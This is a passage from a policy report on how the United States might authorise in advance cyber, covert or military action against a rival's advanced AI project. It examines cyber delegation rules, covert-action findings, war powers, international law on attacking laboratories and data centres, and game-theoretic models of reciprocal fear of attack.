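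Supporters of the new process mainly valued its speed. In WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*, a White House cybersecurity official describes it as much quicker than the old one, though he was praising his own administration's policy. Critics of PPD-20 had complained that its reviews delayed operations unnecessarily, while its defenders saw the reviews as the way to think through all the possible repercussions of an attack.

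The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean* reports worries that, with looser approval, a cyber operation might lead to escalation and military needs might take priority over intelligence needs. The second worry arises because an attack through a secret access point often reveals it, so spies using it lose their source. That loss would matter a great deal with AI, since the source might be the only way to check whether a rival's breakthrough was real.

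The Biden administration considered tightening the delegation in 2022. SC Media's *Reduced DOD cyber oversight criticized*, which relies on a CyberScoop story, reports that the proposed change would have given the State Department a role in decisions. Mike Gallagher, one of the commission's co-chairs, objected in WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges president to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13* that it would involve other agencies "in the midst of the execution phase". His objection would not rule out having diplomats review a plan in advance and then stay out of its execution. Press reports late that year suggested that the Pentagon would keep most of its authority, but no published text confirms what changed.

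Trump extended offensive cyber operations to private companies in August 2026. Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026) explains that his memorandum lets vetted firms spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems under government control. A director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must both approve each operation in writing. They cannot approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. Each firm must also post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

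The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, sees similarities between this approval process and NSPM-13. According to Mondaq's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (2026), officials had until 11 October to write the detailed procedures. The memorandum lets more people carry out attacks, but the government still decides whether to launch them. It also excludes state-directed hackers, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*, so it would not cover a rival's AI project.

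| Document | What outsiders can read | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| PPD-20 (2012) | The text, leaked in 2013 | The president if serious consequences are likely; the secretary of defense in some emergencies |
| Sections 1632 and 1642 (2018) | The law | The president or the secretary of defense |
| NSPM-13 (2018) | Officials' descriptions | The secretary of defense, within limits the president sets |
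| Changes to NSPM-13 (2022) | Press reports and statements by opponents | Unclear |
| Memorandum on private firms (2026) | Published terms | Two directors, for each operation |

### What Congress wrote into law

Congress passed its own, public rules in the defence authorisation act for 2019, which Trump signed in August 2018. Section 1642 covers Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. It applies if the National Command Authority, meaning the president and the secretary of defense, finds that one of them is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the American government or people, including interference in elections. The National Command Authority may then authorise the secretary to take appropriate and proportional action through Cyber Command in foreign cyberspace to disrupt, defeat and deter those attacks.

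In U.S. Congress' *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), the House and Senate negotiators explained that they had added the other three countries to the Senate's version, which had named only Russia. They also removed an explicit authority for surveillance. They were "disappointed" with the executive branch's response to cyberattacks and said its "passivity" had encouraged more of them. These legislators worried that presidents would not act at all, whereas Eisenhower's advisers had worried that commanders might act too readily.

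Section 1642 is a standing authority that applies only when leaders find that a campaign is under way. A single intrusion or a campaign that had ended would not meet this condition. Once leaders make that finding, the wording appears to let one decision cover many operations. While the campaign continued, the arrangement would work much like pre-delegation, with Cyber Command choosing the particular actions.

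American law requires special presidential approval for covert action, but the definition excludes "traditional military activities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*. Section 1632 puts secret military cyber operations in the excluded category. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (Watford, 2023), an article by an army officer, explains that the label determines who must authorise an operation and who hears about it afterwards, even though military and intelligence activities are hard to tell apart in cyberspace.

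The section, now in the U.S. Code as *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, also affirms that the military may operate in cyberspace where there are no hostilities. One purpose it lists is "preparation of the environment", which includes getting ready for later operations. But it applies only to operations that have been "appropriately authorized", and Congress added that the section does not itself authorise any particular operation.

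In exchange, the Defense Department has to keep Congress informed:

- **Within 48 hours** of a sensitive operation, the secretary must notify the defence committees in writing. The U.S. Code counts an operation as sensitive if it targets a country with which the United States is not openly fighting, and if it carries, for example, a medium or high risk of retaliation, side effects or unintended detection.
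- **Every quarter**, the secretary must brief the committees on military cyber operations, and must report separately on any action under section 1642.
- **Every year**, the secretary must report on the four states' attacks and on changes in the American response.
- **Within 15 days** of a delegation, the secretary must tell the armed services committees what cyber powers the president has handed over. The same deadline applies when the secretary approves a plan under those powers, and the notice must list the countries and military objectives involved. Congress added this duty in December 2019, in a different law that confusingly also has a section 1642.

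These notices arrive after the decision, so they cannot stop an operation. The 48-hour rule also exempts covert action. Even so, a few legislators should learn of a new cyber delegation within about two weeks, whereas Eisenhower's nuclear delegation stayed officially secret for about four decades.

Congress widened the underlying authority in December 2022. A new section lets the president authorise Cyber Command to defend against a campaign of cyberattacks by any foreign power, not only the four named ones, if the campaign targets the government or critical infrastructure.

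### What the delegation changed

The Pentagon's September 2018 cyber strategy introduced the phrase "defend forward", which means stopping malicious activity at its source, on foreign networks, before it reaches American ones. *The Domestic Legal Framework*, by the law professor Robert Chesney, connects the strategy to the new laws. It cites an April 2020 letter in which senators from both parties complained directly to General Paul Nakasone, the head of Cyber Command, about foreign hacking of health services and pandemic research.

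The best-known operation came within three months of the new rules. The Washington Post reported in February 2019 that Cyber Command had cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that spread propaganda on American social media, around the day of the November 2018 congressional elections. The disruption lasted a day or more. Trump told a Post columnist in 2020 that he had authorised the attack himself. If so, the president still made the decision in the clearest public example of the new approach, although delegation may have made the operation quicker to prepare and carry out.

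The operation caused no known deaths or serious damage, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. But it had little lasting effect, since people linked to the agency were running fake websites and accounts again before the 2020 election. A brief interruption may be enough for a government that only wants a quiet election day, but a laboratory that lost a day or two would carry on with its research.

Nakasone told Congress in 2021 that Cyber Command had conducted more than two dozen operations against foreign threats to the 2020 election. He did not say how many disrupted anything, and the government has published no comparable count for the years under PPD-20. The pace of operations has probably increased, since officials and critics both say so, but the public figures cannot show by how much.

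The record of standing cyber authorities also offers little evidence about whether adversaries have held back. In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had been inside several American government networks for months through a compromised software supplier. The operation was espionage, which defending forward might never have been able to deter, but it shows that the delegation had not made Russian hackers cautious in general.

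Delegation may also leave a president less informed. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that Cyber Command had placed code inside Russia's electricity grid, and that the new law let the secretary of defense authorize such steps without special presidential approval. Two officials told the newspaper they believed that Trump had not been briefed in any detail. Trump said the story was untrue. If the officials were right, the United States had put part of a nuclear rival's infrastructure at risk without its president knowing the details.

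### Would a rival's AI project qualify?

Suppose a president received the report imagined at the beginning, that a rival's AI systems were designing their own successors, and wanted Cyber Command to disrupt the project. Section 1642 alone would not cover this, because training a model is not an attack.

Government lawyers could try to get around this. China is one of the four named states, and American officials have accused it of large hacking campaigns for years, so the president could plausibly find that a campaign is under way. The law would then permit action against "such attacks", meaning the hacking. That would arguably cover disrupting an AI system that Chinese hackers were using to break into American networks. To justify wrecking a training run because the next model might be dangerous, the lawyers would have to claim that doing so would deter hacking, which would be hard to reconcile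 with the requirement that the action be proportional.

Section 1632 is broader. It lets the military conduct operations to defend the United States and its allies, "including" in response to cyberattacks, which implies that the military may act for other reasons too. But the president would still have to order the operation or delegate authority over AI projects in advance through NSPM-13. No public evidence suggests that any president has done this.

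The older rules indicate how far such a delegation could reasonably go. Under PPD-20, the president had to approve any operation likely to provoke significant retaliation, and sabotaging a rival's most valued project almost certainly meets that test. The emergency exception covered threats from outside cyberspace, but only imminent ones, so it would not have allowed preventive sabotage. The 2026 memorandum sets a similar limit for private firms by excluding anything that may amount to a use of force. Both presidents thus did not delegate the most dangerous operations to subordinates, at least in the public texts.

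Congress could write a new law, since it has already approved cyber operations against conduct that is not a cyberattack. In December 2023 it allowed the secretary of defense to operate in cyberspace against Mexican criminal organisations that smuggle drugs, people or weapons across the southern border. A law about AI could have the same form, with "fully autonomous AI research" in place of smuggling. The comparison fails on substance, however, because smuggling is a crime in both countries and the law provides for consulting the Mexican government where appropriate, while AI research is legal almost everywhere and American companies are doing it too. Even if Congress authorised the sabotage, it might still violate international law.

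The reporting rules are easier to adapt. A president who delegated authority over AI projects would have to notify the armed services committees within 15 days and name the countries where it applied. Some people outside the chain of command would then have a chance to object before an officer used the authority, though the delegation could still be unwise.

### Access takes longer than approval

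Officers with permission to attack a network also need a way into it. Obama's officials acknowledged in PPD-20 that getting one may take "considerable time and effort" if access and tools for a target do not already exist. They told agencies to identify targets in advance, propose the circumstances in which to attack them, and keep the capabilities ready.

Stuxnet shows how long such work can take. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created this computer worm, although neither has acknowledged it. According to the journalist David Sanger, American officials began planning in 2006. The worm damaged about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around the end of 2009. The worm's target was an industrial plant whose equipment changed slowly. An AI laboratory regularly replaces its chips, software and models, so access that an agency gained this year might be useless next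 year.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hidden way into a laboratory has a 50% chance of still working after one year and a one-in-eight chance after three. An agency that wanted an 80% chance of having at least one left after three years would need to start with about a dozen, assuming that they fail independently. If the rival had a 10% chance of finding each one in that time, it would have about a 72% chance of finding at least one. A real agency would replace lost access instead of waiting three years, but each replacement would create another chance of discovery.

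Delegating approval, which takes days, therefore does not shorten preparation, which takes months or years. A delegated order to act on a breakthrough is nearly useless unless the government has already prepared, and preparing means taking a large part of the risk before the order is used.

### Discovery can look like an attack

A rival that finds an intruder in its network often cannot tell whether the intruder came to watch or to destroy. The American texts define the two activities in ways that overlap. Spying under PPD-20 includes collecting information for future operations, and so does surveillance under the 2026 memorandum.

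In 2023 American officials and Microsoft disclosed that a Chinese group, which Microsoft named Volt Typhoon, had hidden itself in American communications, energy, water and transport systems. Partly because the targets had little value for espionage, American agencies concluded the following year that the group was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis. China denied involvement. Officials treated the access itself as a serious threat, although no power station had failed.

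Chinese engineers who found American code in an AI laboratory would face the same puzzle with fewer clues, since such a laboratory is an obvious target for both spies and saboteurs. A government's best protection against attacking on a false alarm is a good view of its rival's research, but gaining that view may look to the rival like preparation for an attack.

### Effects can spread

PPD-20 also noted that even a subtle operation may affect more than its intended target. Stuxnet was supposed to stay within Iran's nuclear programme, but by September 2010 it had infected roughly 100,000 computers, about 40% of them outside Iran. It did little damage to most of them because its designers had made it act only on a particular arrangement of industrial equipment.

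NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine in 2017, had no such restraint. It spread through companies that did business there, halted the shipping firm Maersk's computer systems around the world, and caused damage that the White House estimated at more than $10 billion.

Sanger reports that after Stuxnet escaped, Obama asked his advisers whether to shut the programme down, and then chose to continue. An advance order can specify when an officer may begin an operation, but its drafters would struggle to foresee this kind of surprise, and the officer might not think to ask whether to stop.

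The problem of spread would also arise with AI projects, because their computers are often outside the country that owns the project. Chinese companies have reportedly trained models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia, where the same buildings may serve local banks and hospitals. Disrupting such a project could mean attacking a data centre in Malaysia, perhaps without Malaysia's consent. PPD-20 required officials to settle the question of consent before acting. A commander with delegated authority to disrupt "China's AI projects" might not realise that the question had arisen until the operation was under way.

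## What law would a standing order to act rest on?

The cyber laws that Congress has passed since 2018 mostly deal with attacks on computers, and training an AI model is not one. An American president who wanted a standing order against a rival's AI project would need another legal basis, such as his own constitutional powers, a finding for covert action, or a new law from Congress. Other governments would judge the operation by international law, which it could violate even if American lawyers had approved it.

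### The president's own powers

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. American courts have mostly refused to settle the boundary between these powers, so the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what military action a president may take without asking Congress. *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* (Anderson, 2026) describes the two-part test they use. The president must have a reasonable basis for thinking that force would serve important national interests, and the expected "nature, scope, and duration" of the operation must fall short of a war that needs Congress's approval.

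The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel applied this test to the air strikes that President Trump ordered on three Syrian chemical-weapons sites in April 2018. Its *Memorandum Opinion for the Counsel to the President* (2018) concluded that the strikes did not amount to a war, because the mission was short, involved no ground troops and included efforts to avoid escalation.

A cyberattack on a rival's training runs would probably pass, since it would put few American forces in danger. A missile strike on a data centre in China might start a nuclear war, and lawyers would probably struggle to call its expected scope limited. Any standing order would also require them to approve an operation without knowing its scope. In 2018 they knew which three sites the president meant to hit, but an order signed a year in advance might apply to a data centre that nobody had built yet.

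Anderson notes that the Trump administration's lawyers do not think the UN Charter limits the president's authority under American law. Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Office of Legal Counsel in 2003 and 2004, argues in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* that the only real limits are political. Congress and the public have reined in presidents over Vietnam, Lebanon in 1983 and Somalia in 1993, but he thinks this tends to happen only after a disaster.

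### The sixty-day limit

Congress tried to set a firmer limit in the War Powers Resolution of 1973. A president who sends armed forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, must report to Congress within 48 hours. He must end the operation within 60 days of that report unless Congress authorises it. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

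The war with Iran showed how much room this leaves. American and Israeli forces attacked on 28 February 2026 and Trump reported to Congress on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. That day he wrote to congressional leaders that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April (Roll Call, *Hostilities with Iran terminated, Trump says in war powers letter*, 2026), and his administration argued that the limit no longer applied. But the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports and had fired on an Iranian ship on 19 April (Anderson, *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, 2026). Earlier presidents had also read "hostilities" narrowly. The Obama administration argued that its air campaign in Libya was too limited and low-risk to count.

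In June both chambers of Congress adopted a resolution directing Trump to withdraw from the war in Iran, the first such measure to pass both since the war began, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* reports that Trump ignored it. A similar resolution failed in the Senate in November by 48 votes to 51, and Democrats began to look at cutting off the war's funding instead.

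A standing order on AI would be unlikely to exceed the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. A missile strike could be over in a night, and a cyber operation run from Maryland may not count as sending forces into hostilities at all. The resolution's more important requirement is that the president consult Congress before hostilities "in every possible instance". Presidents have often consulted late, citing urgency, but a president who had signed the order months earlier could not claim there had been no time.

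### A finding for an event that has not happened

Covert sabotage, the second rung of the MAIM ladder, comes under a separate law. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* covers activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. It excludes "traditional" military activities, the category into which Congress put secret military cyber operations, so it mainly concerns the CIA. The law sets these conditions:

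- The president must determine that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security.
- He must put this in a written finding that names every agency with a significant part. In an emergency he can decide first, but the written finding must follow within 48 hours.
- A finding cannot approve something that has already happened, apart from that emergency exception.
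- It cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any statute. The ban does not mention treaties.
- The president must tell the congressional intelligence committees before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can tell only eight congressional leaders, and if he tells nobody beforehand he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why.

The ban on retroactive approval came out of the Iran-Contra affair. In December 1985 President Reagan signed a finding that approved the CIA's help with an arms shipment to Iran the previous month. His national security adviser later destroyed the finding. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), Reagan prohibited retroactive findings in 1987. Congress wrote the ban into law in the intelligence act for 1991, as Conner explains in *Intelligence Oversight*.

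Congress wrote no comparable ban on approving an act too early. It even expected officers to plan new operations under an old finding, because it required the president to notify it of any "significant undertaking" that follows from one. Days after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush signed a finding that officials have described as giving the CIA broad authority to pursue al-Qaeda, long before anyone knew where most of the operations would take place. A finding could therefore probably provide that if AI systems at a rival's laboratory began designing their successors without human direction, the CIA could disrupt the work.

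One objection is that the president must determine that the action "is necessary", but when he signed the order he would be judging a project that did not yet exist. His lawyers could reply that he had judged the action necessary if the order's condition was met, much as a doctor can prescribe a drug for a patient to take only if the pain returns. That reading seems reasonable, though a doctor has usually seen the illness before, and the president would not have seen the project.

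The duty to notify Congress is harder to avoid. An undertaking can count as significant if it risks loss of life, or if its exposure would foreseeably do serious damage to diplomatic relations. Sabotage of a rival's main laboratory would surely meet the second test. The president would therefore have to notify Congress when he signed the finding and again before officers acted on it, unless he claimed an exception. Legislators could not veto the operation, but they could question the president about the evidence. An automatic trigger would leave no time for the second notice, so lawyers would have to argue that the first one covered both.

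The president must also make the finding himself. He could pre-delegate to the CIA director the judgment of whether its condition had been met, but the director could not extend the finding to a laboratory it did not cover. Getting into a laboratory's network beforehand might not require a finding, because the law exempts activities whose main purpose is to collect intelligence.

### Advance permission from Congress

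Congress has sometimes authorised force before a president had decided to use it. In January 1955 Communist Chinese forces were shelling islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and Eisenhower asked for authority to respond if they went further. The Formosa Resolution passed by 410 votes to 3 in the House and 85 to 3 in the Senate. It allowed him to use American forces "as he deems necessary" to protect Taiwan, then often called Formosa, and the nearby Pescadores islands from armed attack. He could also protect "related positions and territories" in friendly hands. The wording left open whether this included Quemoy and Matsu, two island groups close to the mainland, which left Beijing uncertain whether he would defend them.

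Eisenhower never went to war under the Formosa Resolution. When China shelled Quemoy again in 1958, his government cited it while American warships escorted supply convoys towards the island. The resolution was due to expire once a president reported that the area was secure, but no president did, and Congress didn't repeal it until 1974. The condition was fairly clear and the decision stayed with the president, yet the permission lasted nearly two decades after the crisis that produced it.

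The authorisation of September 2001 shows how a law can be read more broadly when its target is less clear. Congress allowed the president to use force against those he "determines" had planned, carried out or aided the September 11 attacks, or had sheltered those responsible. It refused the White House's request for authority to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. Later administrations claimed part of that authority by reading the law to cover "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, and cited it for operations in more than a dozen countries. In 2014 the Obama administration applied it to Islamic State, which had broken with al-Qaeda and was fighting it.

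During Trump's first term, officials suggested that the 2001 law might cover Iran, but Anderson reports that few found this persuasive. When the administration killed the Iranian commander Qassem Soleimani in 2020, it instead cited a 2002 authorisation for war with Iraq, which Congress did not repeal until late 2025.

A law that authorised force against states conducting "fully autonomous AI research" would be easier to stretch than either of these. The president would decide which laboratories met the description, and companies are automating research gradually, so more would arguably qualify each year. The War Powers Resolution would at least require Congress to authorise hostilities explicitly, so a president could not infer permission from a general law on AI security. An expiry date would also force a later Congress to decide whether the danger had changed.

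### China's Anti-Secession Law

China passed a standing law of this kind on Taiwan in March 2005. Article 8 of the Anti-Secession Law provides that the state "shall" use non-peaceful means if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession in fact, under any name or by any method; if "major incidents" occur that would entail secession; or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification are "completely exhausted".

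The State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission decide on the measures under Article 8 and carry them out, so the article is not an automatic trigger despite the word "shall." They must then promptly report to the legislature's standing committee. In this report's terms, Article 8 combines a red line with a standing authority, and the leaders who would order an attack also judge whether anyone has crossed the line. No outside event could prove that peaceful means were exhausted, and Beijing could reach that conclusion on any day or never.

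China has not used force under Article 8 of its Anti-Secession Law in more than twenty years, although it has accused several Taiwanese leaders of separatism. The article's broad wording probably made this restraint easier. Because the article uses the word "shall", a precise condition might have made Chinese leaders look weak when they did nothing. Under the broad wording, they can always say its conditions have not been met. A similar law about a rival's AI would also let a government decline to act, but the rival would learn little from it about what to avoid.

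### Is a rival's research an armed attack?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States, China and Russia each have a veto, so none of them could expect permission to attack another. The remaining exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

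Most authorities extend the right of self-defence to an imminent attack. The classic test of imminence comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

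A rival's AI research falls far short of this test. Nobody is using force, and the rival may never intend to. Webster's last phrase is especially awkward for advocates of a standing order. Advance authority is most valuable when a leader has no time to think, but a leader with ten days to choose between sabotage, protest and an offer of talks has both time to deliberate and a choice of means. An action planned in advance can still meet the test if the need for it arises in an instant, as when a ship's crew returns fire under standing rules.

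The ability to do harm does not amount to an attack either. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* notes that in 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to treat the possession of nuclear weapons as an unlawful threat by itself, which matched the American position. If a state may own weapons that can destroy its neighbours, it is hard to argue that it may not train a model that might later help design such weapons.

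Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be an act of war. The best legal argument for this would use the broad American view of imminence. According to Anderson, American lawyers weigh the "nature and immediacy of the threat" and whether it belongs to a pattern of armed activity. They have also considered whether there will be another chance to act effectively, and a state would fear having no later chance if a rival began an intelligence recursion. But all of these factors concern an expected attack, so a government would still need evidence that the rival planned to use its AI against others, not only that it soon could.

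Threatening to attack can be illegal too. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that if a use of force would be unlawful, declaring readiness to use it is a prohibited threat. A government that published an escalation ladder that included kinetic attack might breach the UN Charter even if it never attacked, unless it limited the threat to cases of lawful self-defence.

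Sabotage that causes no physical damage is harder to classify. The Tallinn Manual, a study of cyber operations by international lawyers, counts operations that injure people or damage objects as uses of force. Ruining chips would qualify, but corrupting a training run might not. It could still be unlawful interference in another state's affairs. A state can sometimes answer an illegal act with a measure that would otherwise be illegal, but no general rule of international law prohibits AI research. MIRI's draft treaty would create such a prohibition for its members.

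Covert sabotage also fits badly with Article 51, because a state acting in self-defence must report immediately to the Security Council. In its 1986 judgment on American actions against Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice said that a failure to report may indicate that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

### Osirak and Iran

The closest precedent for attacking a research project is Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981. Israel said that Iraq meant to build nuclear weapons, and that the reactor had to be bombed before it started up because a later strike would spread radioactive material over the city. The argument for acting early against an AI project is similar. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487. Just Security quotes the US view that the "military capacity to injure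 or even to destroy" another state does not justify defensive force.

Few governments protested when Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, but Israel did not officially admit the strike for more than a decade, so it offered no legal argument for others to accept or reject.

The strikes on Iran were much larger. Israel attacked in June 2025, and American aircraft joined in by bombing three nuclear sites. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) calls both campaigns "manifest violations" of the Charter, and Iran made the same complaint in a letter that the United Nations (2025) circulated. When the United States attacked again in February 2026, it told the Security Council that this was the latest stage of an existing armed conflict, in a *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2026). The State Department's legal adviser developed the argument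 in April. These are the main positions, with how each would apply to a first attack on a rival's AI laboratory:

| Position on the strikes | Reasoning | Applied to an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful | Iran had not carried out an armed attack that justified them, and none was imminent | The attack would be unlawful too |
| Part of a continuing war | Israel, the United States and Iran were already fighting, so each strike did not need a new justification | Available only if the two states were already at war |
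| Defence of an ally | The United States acted at Israel's request | Available only if the rival had attacked an ally, or was about to |
| Defence against an imminent threat, broadly defined | Israel said Iran was speeding up its nuclear and missile programmes and had threatened Israel's existence | Arguable, with good evidence of hostile intent |

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, but the official defence of those efforts would do little to justify MAIM. Just Security notes that the State Department did not claim that an Iranian attack was imminent. Its defence relied on years of violence between the United States and Iran, and the United States and China have no such history. Critics reject the argument even for Iran, because Trump had declared the June 2025 war over. Anderson accepts that states in a continuing conflict need not justify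 each strike separately, but the force they use must still be necessary and proportionate to the threat.

The reactions of other governments are mixed evidence for the view that norms are changing. In 2025 the G7 countries affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, whereas its 1981 strike on Osirak was condemned. In 2026, Anderson reports, only Australia and Canada endorsed the campaign in its first days, and Britain reportedly refused to let American forces use its bases because it thought the operation was probably illegal. China and Russia condemned the attacks as violations of international law. That position would make it awkward for China to defend sabotage of an American laboratory. The United States would likewise have to explain its vote to condemn the Osirak strike.

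### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The law of armed conflict, a separate body of law, governs what states may attack once fighting has begun, whoever started it. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 gave lawyers a real example to consider. Drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. About 60 cloud services failed, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

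Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains when a data centre is a lawful target. It is a civilian object unless it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Processing intelligence or running military AI would count as an effective contribution. A contract between the owner and the armed forces is not enough, and neither is having once been used to train a military model. Future military use can count only if it is almost certain. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian. Nobody has shown publicly whether any armed force was using the sites that Iran hit, so it is still unclear whether the strikes were lawful. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, takes the stricter position that data centres should not be lawful targets.

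A data centre might have one hall that trains a company's next model, one that answers customers' questions, and one that analyses satellite images for the army. In a war, the third hall would make the building a military objective. The United States and Israel hold that if an attacker cannot hit one part without the others, the whole building is a lawful target, and the attacker need not weigh the damage to the civilian halls. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many others think the attacker must weigh that damage and use a more precise method if possible, such as a cyberattack on the army's servers alone. The training hall is the one that worries the rival, but on either view it does not make the building a target unless its model is almost certainly going to military use.

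A first strike in peacetime would be harder still to justify. The attack would start the armed conflict, so the attacker would have to show that the laboratory was contributing to military action when none was under way. The engineers inside would be civilians, and the attacker would have to weigh their expected deaths against the advantage it hoped to gain. Destroying a model that might become dangerous next year would offer only a potential advantage, which is not enough to justify the attack.

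According to Iranian state television, the Revolutionary Guards struck Amazon's sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The law requires an attacker to know what role a site plays before attacking it. A government that suspected an AI in a rival's laboratory was recursively improving itself could not lawfully bomb the laboratory to find out.

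## Does it become more dangerous when both rivals commit in advance?

A government that plans its response to a rival's AI breakthrough should expect the rival to do the same. American officials might prepare to disrupt a Chinese laboratory while Chinese officials prepared to disrupt an American one, and each side would probably learn something about the other's plans. Both would then have to worry about the rival's standing orders as well as its AI. Fear of those orders could lead to an attack even if neither country was close to a breakthrough.

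### The burglar downstairs

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND paper on the nuclear version of this problem, Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents who both preferred peace could reason their way into a war. The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* (reissued as Schelling, 1980). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the householder might shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar might shoot because he guesses that the householder thinks so.

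Schelling asked whether such fears multiply, so that a small chance of attack grows into a large one, and found that they don't for players who calculate. In his example, each player gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for being surprised, and 0 if both attack. Each player also has a known chance of attacking even when he shouldn't, perhaps because he is irrational or somebody launches the force by mistake. With these payoffs, a player should attack only if the other's chance is above 50%. If both chances are 20%, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If both are 80%, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

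If one player has an 80% chance of being unreliable and the other a 20% chance, the safer player attacks in self-defence. The more dangerous player knows this and attacks too, although he would also have preferred peace. One player's likely unreliability is enough to cause a war even when both are in fact calculating. Fear of attack adds no risk of war below the threshold, but makes war certain above it.

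Fears do multiply if the players are nervous, meaning that each becomes steadily more likely to shoot as he grows more afraid. In an invented example where each player's chance of shooting is 20% plus half of the other's chance, both chances settle at 40%, twice the original figure. Schelling also showed that calm players can behave similarly if they rely on a warning system that is sometimes wrong.

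Two intelligence agencies could produce the same spiral if each lowered its standard of evidence whenever the other seemed more afraid.

### The cost of waiting

*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) gave a simpler formula for the same decision. Ellsberg defined a state's "critical risk" as the chance of an enemy attack at which striking and waiting look equally good. It equals the value of peace minus the value of striking first, divided by the value of peace minus the value of being struck first.

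If peace counts as zero, the formula needs only two costs. Striking costs a state *a*. Waiting costs it *b* if the rival strikes and nothing if the rival does not. If *p* is the chance that the rival strikes, waiting costs *p* × *b* on average, so the state should strike only if

*p* > *a* / *b*.

With invented losses of *a* = 30 and *b* = 100, the threshold is 30%. At first, each government thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will attack deliberately. Each would lose 20 on average by waiting, which is less than 30, so both wait.

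Then each government sets up an automatic trigger, and each thinks there is a 15% chance that the other's will fire falsely. If this risk is independent of the 20% risk of attack that each already faced, the chance of avoiding both is 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%, so the chance of being attacked is 32%. Waiting now carries an expected loss of 32, and each government does better by striking. Each also knows that the other has made the same calculation, so it should now expect an attack for certain.

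Neither government has become more hostile, and neither AI project has advanced. The triggers alone pushed the fear over the threshold. How reliable a trigger has to be depends on how much the rivals already fear each other:

| Fear of deliberate attack | Chance of a false trigger at which waiting fails |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 25% | 7% |

Ellsberg thought that the worse an attack looked compared with waiting, the more care leaders would take to prevent false alarms and unauthorised acts. If so, the risk of a false trigger would be highest among rivals who were already close to striking, and who, according to the table, have the least room for error.

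The danger also grows with the length of the rivalry. In another version of Schelling's game, the players take turns, and a small chance of an irrational attack on each turn adds up. A 3% chance of a false trigger each month comes to about 31% over a year, which is above the 30% threshold even without any fear of deliberate attack. A player who foresees this attacks on his first turn. Unlike Schelling's players, real governments can repair or switch off a trigger instead of attacking.

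### One trigger or two?

In the model, one side's unreliable trigger is enough to make the other side strike. A second trigger adds a different danger, because each trigger can set off the other.

If only the United States had an automatic trigger and it fired by mistake, Chinese leaders could ask for an explanation and hold back. If China also had a trigger for answering sabotage, its leaders would not have that choice. A mistake on either side would then start an exchange. If each side had an independent 15% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 28%.

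The danger also depends on what sets off the trigger. A trigger for retaliation after an attack makes attacking worse for the attacker. If it raised *a* from 30 to 60 in the example, the threshold would double to 60%, and a 32% fear would no longer justify a strike. The Soviet Perimeter system was close to this kind of trigger.

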